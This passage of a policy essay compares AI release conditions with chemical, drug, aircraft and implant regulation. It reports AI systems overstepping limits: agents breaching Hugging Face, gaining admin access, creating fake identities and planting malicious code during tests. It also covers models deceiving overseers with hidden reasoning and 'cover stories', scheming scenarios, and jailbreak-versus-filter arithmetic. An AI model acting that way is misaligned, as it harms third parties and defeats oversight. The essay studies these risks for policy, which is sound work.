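Congress reformed the law in 2016, with support from the chemical industry. It removed EPA's duty to choose the least burdensome rule, told the agency to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. It also reversed the default for new chemicals. A company must now wait until EPA has made a formal finding about its chemical and taken any action the finding requires.

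EPA still had 90 days to review each new chemical, but GAO found that in most years from 2017 to 2022 it completed fewer than 10% of its reviews on time. More than half took over 180 days. In May 2022, 10% of the reviews it had received in 2018 were still unfinished. The agency does not consider these deadlines missed, because in almost every case the company had agreed to pause the review period. That is a weak defence, since a company that cannot sell without EPA's finding has little choice but to agree.

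The main cause of the delays was a shortage of staff. EPA's budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level for six years after the reform, although it now had to decide every case. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two specialists in assessing human health risks. Companies also caused delays by sending information late, which forced EPA to redo its calculations.

A simplified example shows the effect of the default when a reviewer has too much work. Suppose an agency receives 100 products a year, 5 of them dangerous, and can review only 60, which it picks at random.

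| | Silence means consent | Silence means waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products sold without review each year | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless products held up in the first year | 0 | 38 |
| Unreviewed products waiting after three years | 0 | 120 |

Good screening would improve the first column, because the agency would review most of the dangerous products first. More staff would improve both columns. OpenAI's plan for CAISI has the same default as the 1976 law, since a developer may release its model if the testers run out of time.

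The queue can also harm health. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace, so a delay keeps people exposed to the older chemical. An environmental group replied that the law exists to ensure thorough reviews and that speed is the wrong measure. Both points can be true, but nobody knows how many of the waiting chemicals would replace a more harmful one.

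Delays can eventually threaten the default. The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby, counts 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 are past the deadline and 307 have waited more than a year. Manufacturing Dive reports that chemical trade groups want Congress to change the law again, and both the House and the Senate have drafted bills. The Senate draft would change how EPA decides on new chemicals and extend by 20 years its power to charge companies fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). For now, the fees depend on a stopgap funding law from September (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

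The reform has done less for existing chemicals than its supporters hoped. In March 2024, EPA banned chrysotile, the one type of asbestos that companies still imported. Two months later it issued a rule that prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and put strict controls on the rest. On September 15, 2026, the court that had rejected an earlier asbestos ban in 1991 struck down the methylene chloride rule. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the rule no longer has any effect.

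This time the court rejected EPA's assessment of the risk itself, which it found arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence. It could no longer object that EPA had skipped milder remedies. Bergeson (2026) concludes in *The East Fork Decision* that EPA cannot dismiss information in its records without a robust justification. EPA had begun evaluating the solvent in December 2016, and after almost ten years of work it had no rule. The reform made companies wait for permission to make a new chemical, but EPA still has to prove its case against a chemical already on sale.

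### Two years to change the Vioxx label

Because the FDA can refuse a new drug, it has much more power before the drug is sold than the EPA had under the 1976 law. Until 2007, the FDA lost most of that power once it approved a drug.

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Merck promoted it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000, VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, found that those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, an older drug. But they also had 20 heart attacks, against 4 in the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did not harm it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

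In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee recommended telling doctors about the heart attacks seen in VIGOR, Merck's trial of Vioxx. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, later told a Senate committee that the agency could not simply order new wording for a label and had to negotiate it with the company. The talks lasted until April 2002, more than two years after Merck had learned of the trial's results. The new label described the heart attacks under "precautions", a less prominent section than "warnings".

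The FDA had a stronger power, which was to move to withdraw its approval, but Merck could have demanded a hearing, and the evidence was ambiguous. Withdrawal would also have taken the drug from patients whose stomachs could not tolerate the alternatives. The agency could threaten withdrawal or make a modest request, and Merck knew that withdrawal was unlikely.

A different trial ended the dispute. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, this time against a placebo, and found that the drug roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Merck withdrew it worldwide on September 30, 2004. Even then, an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back.

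David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed the estimate. It counts cases rather than deaths, and it applies the added risk measured in particular groups of patients to everyone who took the drug, although those people differed in dose, length of treatment and health.

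The delay over the label accounts for only part of this harm. If the cases were spread evenly over the 64 months that Vioxx was on sale, Graham's range comes to about 1,400 to 2,200 a month, or 19,000 to 31,000 during the 14 months between the committee's advice and the new label. If a prompt label would have prevented a tenth of those cases, the delay led to roughly 1,900 to 3,100 of them. Nobody knows the true share, because doctors often pay little attention to labels.

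In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the intermediate powers it had lacked. If the agency learns of a new danger from a drug, it can notify the company, which has 30 days to propose new label wording or object. Talks can then last up to 30 days, or longer if the FDA extends them, and the FDA has 15 days after they end to order a label change. It can also require new safety studies of a drug already on sale, and restrict who may prescribe or receive it. Companies that disobey face fines, which the law originally capped at $10 million per proceeding.

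### Medicines sold before the proof is complete

The FDA also approves some medicines on the condition that the maker later proves they work. It created this route, called accelerated approval, in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while trials continued. At first, a company need only show that its drug improves a measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as whether tumours shrink in the case of a cancer drug. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, which usually tests whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't carry it out, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

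Accelerated approval has helped many patients. Several of the drugs that transformed HIV treatment in the mid-1990s came through the accelerated route, and US deaths from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. In 2001 the FDA approved imatinib for a type of leukaemia less than three months after the company applied. In the main trial that followed, about 89% of patients on the drug were alive after five years. FDA researchers reported in 2018 that trials had confirmed 51 accelerated cancer approvals, after a median of 3.4 years. Under the ordinary rules, many patients would have spent those years without the drugs, and some would have died.

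The requirement to complete confirmatory trials after approval has a mixed record. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of these approvals were recent, but 35 of the trials were past their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

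Finished trials do not always show that a drug helps patients, either. Ian Liu and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Companies had withdrawn 10 of them, 7 were still unresolved, and the FDA had converted 29 into regular approvals. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, so the agency had accepted weaker evidence for at least nine. However, the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

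A company that resists can greatly slow the process. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but its maker asked for a hearing. The maker argued that Makena might still help American women at higher risk, since most of the women in the trial lived elsewhere. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

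In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report their progress every six months, makes it illegal not to pursue a trial diligently, and gives the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug made by Regeneron, and the company said the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. The delay gave Regeneron a strong reason to recruit patients quickly, but people who had run out of other treatments had to wait.

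### What makes a condition hold

A deadline achieves little if missing it is profitable. Suppose a drug earns its maker $200 million a year, and there is a 40% chance that its confirmatory trial will fail and end sales. Each year of delay is then worth an average of $80 million to the company, so a $10 million fine would not make it hurry. The threat of losing the right to sell the drug would, but only if the company expected the regulator to carry it out. The maker of Makena gained years of sales by contesting the drug's withdrawal. The 2022 rule avoids much of this problem by making the company start the trial while it still needs the FDA's approval.

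The chemicals law provides a similar comparison within one agency. By 2005 EPA's reviews had led to action on about 11% of new chemicals, but the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups out of 62,000. The 11% includes voluntary withdrawals and mild controls, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to fully explain it. A company with a new chemical had no customers for it yet and might abandon it over the price of a test. By the time EPA tried to ban asbestos, whole industries depended on it and could pay for years of litigation.

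Conditions also fail when nobody checks whether the product is still the one the regulator reviewed. The EPA could judge a chemical safe at the volume a company had forecast and never learn that production had grown tenfold. Merck discovered Vioxx's danger to the heart because it happened to run two more trials for other purposes. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order such trials, so it no longer has to rely on companies choosing to run them.

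The success of accelerated approval also depends on who takes the risk. An unproven drug may harm a patient with advanced leukaemia, but it could also save the same patient, who can weigh the choice with a doctor. Workers who breathed asbestos dust seldom had such a choice, and much of the benefit went to other people.

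## Which AI risks can conditions on release reduce?

The FDA's terms for unproven cancer drugs work best when the agency can name the trial it wants and take the drug back if the trial fails. A reviewer could treat some AI risks in much the same way. For other risks there is no reliable safeguard to ask for, or the harm happens somewhere that a release decision doesn't reach. Five questions help to sort them:

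1. Does the harm pass through the release? Terms on a release cannot prevent harm that happens before it or without it.
2. Does a safeguard exist whose effect someone can check? If not, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer has met a condition.
3. Can the developer undo the release? If so, mistakes cost less and the reviewer can tighten the terms later.
4. Does whoever decides on the release bear much of the harm? If so, advice may be enough.
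5. Does the harm come from one release or from many together? A reviewer who examines one model at a time has little control over a total.

Conditions can still work on a developer that would bear little of the harm, but such a developer won't act on advice alone. The developer in the worked example installed safeguard B only when compelled to. A bad answer to any of the other questions weakens the conditions themselves.

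### Biological misuse of a hosted model

If a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, the developer can block a user's request for help growing a dangerous virus, record it and close the account. Testers can check how well the filters work by attacking them, as the UK's AI Security Institute did at OpenAI.

Hosting helps because the attacker has to make repeated attempts on a system the developer monitors. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers, the filters stop 95% of attempts, and monitoring detects one attempt in fifty. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs about 200, and the developer catches them about 97% of the time before the tenth answer. A universal jailbreak reduces the number of attempts needed. If the attacker finds one after 20 attempts and every later question gets through, they need only 30 attempts in total and escape detection more than half the time.

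The developer can tighten the filters or switch the model off at any time, but neither step can retract answers the model has already given. The developer would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so it may refuse to pay for filters that annoy its customers unless someone can require them. Binding conditions can therefore reduce this risk much more than advice alone, as long as no other model freely gives the same help.

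Limits on access to specialised biological AI tools may be easier to get around. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited information. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tool protects much less.

### Faults that retraining can fix

The flattering version of GPT-4o caused harm through its release, and OpenAI could have tested for flattery beforehand. The company withdrew the update within days, the users it flattered were OpenAI's own customers, and no other developer's model contributed to the harm. Advice is often enough in such cases, because the developer wants to fix the fault once someone has demonstrated it. A binding condition adds most when a launch date is close. For example, a reviewer able to set binding conditions could have required a second round of Apollo's tests,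 with new scenarios, as a condition of releasing Claude Opus 4.

### A head start for defenders

A model that can find security flaws helps attackers break into software, but it also helps the software's owners fix it. A condition on release could give the owners access first. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. About 50 organisations, including Apple and Cisco, got access through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic did not hand over the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that customers of Amazon's cloud service, for example, could use the hosted model only if their organisation was on an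 approved list.

Partners that could repair their own code gained a lot. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress was slower with open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and far fewer flaws reached repair than discovery:

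| Serious flaws in open-source software by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. Across all severities, they had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws (6%), according to the Anthropic dashboard that the security site Openwall (2026) quoted the next day. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some repairs. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so finding them faster did not improve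 safety at the same rate.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious, criticised Anthropic for withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders could not check its totals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it. The case for restricting Mythos rests more on its ability to exploit flaws, and some of the evidence for that ability came from outside Anthropic. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

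Anthropic had expected a head start of six to eighteen months before another company released a model with similar hacking skills. But about three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times. With ten attempts each, even that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, so its release did not automatically give attackers the same capabilities that OpenAI's engineers had. But the time defenders had left now depended on both companies' safeguards, rather than on Anthropic's restraint alone.

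Anthropic ended its delay after nine weeks, when it released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. By convention, software makers get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it, so the delay was shorter than the normal time for repairs. Fable's safeguards were meant to extend protection beyond the delay. Yet as late as June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough to launch. If a reviewer had set the condition for release, the reviewer would have decided when Anthropic had met it.

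By autumn, software makers were fixing many flaws. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). We would expect this if defenders had used their head start well. But publicly available models can also find many flaws, so nobody knows how much of the repair work was due to Project Glasswing. The delay clearly helped organisations with the staff to fix their own software, but it helped volunteers who already had more reports than they could handle much less.

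### Harm inside the company

Conditions on release do nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research study, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected such models to become more common. AI that can do AI research replaces a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff. The leading developer gains the most from using it, and so has a reason to keep its best model away from competitors.

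The study describes two dangers. In one, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its research, and the model gains access and resources undetected. In the other, a company's AI improves so quickly in secret that the company gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Stix and colleagues recommend that safety frameworks explicitly cover internal use, with tests for scheming before a model is used and limits on who may use it and for what. They also propose a board to oversee these decisions, disclosure to selected government agencies, and joint emergency plans.

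In 2025 these scenarios rested mostly on reasoning, because the public knew very little about internal use. More evidence was available a year later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal-only research model was mainly responsible for the breach, and that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete hacking tests, which is quite different from the secret disloyalty that Apollo feared. Even so, they broke into another company, and no condition on a release could have prevented it.

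Some internal models will never be considered for release. In August Anthropic described an exploratory system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Reviewers' own tests can also cause harm. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). A law requiring more testing before release would create more occasions for such incidents, unless testers contained the models better.

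Some of the people closest to these models doubt that they are safe to release at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and the article cannot establish what share of employees agree. But the sources had seen models that outsiders had not, and both companies were already dealing with failures. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) had described the investigations,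 though the number of incidents is weak evidence of how many were serious.

In response to the November report, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the problem more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

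Blocking the release of these models would protect the public from misuse, but developers would keep running them internally. It could make internal use more attractive, because a developer that cannot sell a model will want some other return on what it spent. Blocking release would also cut the income that pays for the next model, which might slow development. That effect would be weaker if the developer could sell software, research or other products made with the unreleased model.

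### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without the filters and account checks that run on the developer's servers. In its June proposal for US legislation, Anthropic (2026) warned that a safe release does not make a model safe if someone can steal or secretly copy it.

A stolen model can cause harm whether or not its developer releases it, and the developer cannot undo that harm by withdrawing its product. A reviewer could require good security as a condition of release, but a thief might have taken the model months earlier, during training or internal use. Anthropic's proposal would therefore require developers to protect their whole development process from both insiders and outside attackers.

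Two similar problems do arise from release. Rivals can distill the model, and criminals can buy illegally resold access through someone else's account. A reviewer can reduce both by requiring the developer to verify customers and watch for unusual patterns of use.

### Open weights

Nobody can undo the release of open weights, and this makes most other conditions unenforceable. People run a downloaded model on their own computers, so the developer cannot monitor their requests or close their accounts. Users can leave out any filter that came with the model, and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. If the developer publishes a safer version, nobody has to switch to it. A licence can forbid misuse, but to enforce it the developer has to find the person responsible and win in court, which is little help against a criminal gang in another country.

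The useful conditions are therefore those the developer can meet before publishing the model. The developer can test what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or filter dangerous material out of the training data. The effects of filtering may not last either. AISI studied filtering in open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training by the user).

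Attackers already use open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed attackers' gains in speed, scale and cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the programming interface through which customers use a hosted model. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its evidence so far shows that AI makes familiar attacks cheaper and more persistent, but doesn't show that open models have made new kinds of attack possible.

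Terms on hosted models may only delay such misuse. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap held, open models would have matched Mythos Preview's abilities between August and November 2026. The rise in attacks that the NCSC saw began in that period, but the attackers used old weaknesses, so they may not have needed a model that good.

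The argument for open release starts from the same fact, that nobody can take the model away. Companies that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew it under government pressure. A company with its own copy of a model cannot lose it this way. Hugging Face was running a Chinese model on its own machines when it fought off OpenAI's agents, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Open release also lets independent researchers study a model without its developer's permission and makes users less dependent on a few large companies.

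Supporters of open release add that holding a model back achieves little if others can easily build the same thing. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared a flood of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the engineer Chip Huyen objected at the time that the work was very easy to replicate, though she thought the precedent might be useful. The fears turned out to be overblown, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

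Both sides could agree on publishing a model that is no more capable than those already available for download, since this adds little danger and some benefit. They disagree mainly about the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. If defences are ready by then, publication may do more good than harm. If they aren't, a reviewer cannot correct the mistake later, so it needs the power to refuse publication or at least delay it.

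### Aims that tests cannot rule out

A reviewer can require a developer to fix misbehaviour that shows up in tests, but cannot usefully require proof that a model has no hidden aims, because nobody can reliably check for them. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Hubinger hoped that new techniques would help, such as interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings instead of its behaviour.

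Until such techniques work, a condition that requires good test results could even mislead the reviewer. The developer could retrain the model until it passed, and the reviewer would not know whether the training had removed the bad aim or taught the model to conceal it.

Conditions can still limit what a disloyal model can do. A reviewer might require that the model have no access to passwords, or that a person approve any action that is hard to reverse. These limits help regardless of the model's aims, provided it can't get around them. They are easier to check than those aims, but they become less reliable as models get better at breaking into computer systems. Refusing the release would keep the model away from outside users but leave it inside the company, where it might be helping to build its successor.

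### Rivalry and gradual social change

Competition can make AI development more dangerous even if every developer meets the conditions on its own model. A company that waits for more safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and may train its next model faster to catch up. The harm comes from many companies' decisions combined, and each company bears only part of it. When OpenAI slowed down Astra, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that humans who want to stay in charge will need "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

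Conditions that bind every leading developer reduce the incentive to move to a laxer competitor, at least where the law applies. But companies under the same release rules can still race each other in training and internal use. The rules that OpenAI and other developers wrote for themselves are weaker still, because several let a company relax its safeguards after a rival has done so.

Gradual social effects, such as job losses or growing dependence on AI for advice, also build up over many releases. No single model causes them, so a reviewer could nearly always find one more release acceptable. Withdrawing one product would change little, since its users would move to another. Taxes, unemployment insurance and competition law suit these effects better than conditions on any particular model because they address the total effect.

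Khan points out that the plan OpenAI proposed for CAISI defines safety as covering only catastrophic risks, which leaves out job losses, privacy, discrimination and fraud. Leaving out job losses makes sense for a body that reviews individual models. But a reviewer can test a single product for discrimination and fraud and require specific repairs. Conditions on release could therefore address both, and the plan excludes them by choosing a narrower remit for the reviewer.

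### Which power works on which risk

The table roughly rates how much each power could reduce each risk. Control of development means authority over training and internal use, including authority to stop them.

| Risk | Advice | Binding conditions | Refusal of release | Control of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse of a hosted model | Some | Much | Much, until another model offers the same help | Much |
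| Faults that retraining can fix | Much | Much | Much, but at a needless cost | Much, but seldom necessary |
| Cyber misuse of a hosted model | Some | Much, until rivals catch up | Much, until rivals catch up | Much, if it covers rivals |
| Harm during training and internal use | Some, if the reviewer arrives early | Little | Little | Much |
| Theft of the model | Some, if the reviewer arrives early | Little | Little | Much, through security rules |
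| Misuse of open weights | Some, before publication | Little after download | Much, until another open model catches up | Much, if it covers other developers |
| Hidden misaligned aims | Little | Some, by limiting what the model can reach | Some, outside the company only | Some, or much if training stops |
| Competitive pressure | Little | Some, if they bind every leading developer | Some, if it applies to every leading developer | Much, if it covers every leading developer |
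| Gradual social effects | Little | Little | Little | Some, by slowing the whole industry |

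## Do reviewers who can refuse do better?

A power to refuse is of little use unless the reviewer learns of the danger and is willing to act on it. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had that power and still certified the Boeing 737 MAX. A German certification company also had it, but issued a certificate for breast implants that a French firm was filling with industrial silicone.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

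Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies the design. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

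The FAA knew little about the danger, partly because it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. These "authorized representatives" checked designs against FAA rules while Boeing paid their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes what some of them knew:

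- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
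- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

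Some of this silence was allowed. Boeing had no duty to report the simulator test, for example. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that the agency and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA had "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash, so it did not know that it should use its power to refuse the aircraft.

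Better information might not have been enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the grounded MAX could return to service.

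In the FAA's defence, flying in the United States had become extremely safe under the same system of delegation, and the agency could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. An AI regulator would also be short of experts and tempted to rely on the developer's staff.

### Implants with the wrong silicone

The implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in March 2004. By then PIP had been using an unapproved gel for over a year. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and authorities advised women to have their implants removed because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. About 30,000 French women had received them and more than 18,000 had them taken out, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

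TÜV could have refused the certificate or withdrawn it later, but its job was mainly to check PIP's procedures. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the maker's business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

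The rule was close to circular, because a certifier had to investigate thoroughly once it had grounds for suspicion, but the best grounds were in records it had no general duty to read. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but had left the figures for the approved gel accurate. Those figures showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. Staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

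French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. A commercial court held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015 (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. TÜV's auditors should have looked further because they had said they checked PIP's purchases of raw materials, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). In 2021 a court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)).

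The same highest court (Cour de cassation, 2023) upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. The missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. But the judges sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon, because the 2021 ruling had blamed TÜV for implants certified from 2001, before the fraud began. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP deceived the company with a sophisticated fraud, and that TÜV's role was to verify procedures, not to test implants. Criminal courts did recognise TÜV as a victim of the fraud, but being a victim does not rule out negligence.

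EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits of the makers of such devices at least once every five years.

### When an adviser stops more than a gatekeeper

The two failures call for different remedies. The people at Boeing who knew about the danger answered to the company, so the FAA needed its own engineers or a strict requirement that Boeing report such dangers. TÜV was already looking at PIP's purchases and needed to compare them with the number of implants.

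A well-informed adviser can prevent more harm than a badly informed gatekeeper. Suppose a gatekeeper detects 30% of dangerous products and blocks them all, while an adviser detects 80% and persuades the makers to hold back half of them. The adviser then keeps 40% of dangerous products off the market, compared with the gatekeeper's 30%. The gatekeeper's approval may also make the dangerous products it misses more harmful, because surgeons and patients take fewer precautions with a certified product.

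An AI developer could make a substitution like PIP's by getting one model approved and running another. A reviewer could guard against this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it tested and checking it, without notice, against the weights on the developer's servers. That check would not reveal a flaw like the one in MCAS, which was in the approved design. To find such a flaw, the reviewer would need the developer's own test results, including the unfavorable ones.

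### What refusal prevented

The best-known success of a reviewer who withheld approval is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It was already on sale in West Germany when the American company Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more. Each time Merrell resubmitted its application, the 60 days began again.

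One of Kelsey's concerns about thalidomide was nerve damage in adults. She did not know that it harmed unborn children. In November 1961, while she was still waiting for satisfactory evidence, doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some caused by samples Merrell had given to doctors. If Americans had used the drug as widely as West Germans did, there would probably have been thousands of American cases.

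Critics think the thalidomide case proves less than people suppose. Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue in Regulation (2024), a magazine sceptical of government controls, that the FDA had not rejected the drug and would probably have approved it eventually. They quote drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law Congress passed in 1962 would not have kept it off the US market, because the usual animal tests might have missed the danger.

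Both points may be right, but Kelsey only had to wait for evidence that thalidomide was dangerous, not produce it herself. The evidence came from other countries, where the drug had already harmed families. A regulator delaying the first AI model with some dangerous ability could not learn from earlier releases elsewhere, so it would have to use the delay for testing.

### The medicines that came late or never

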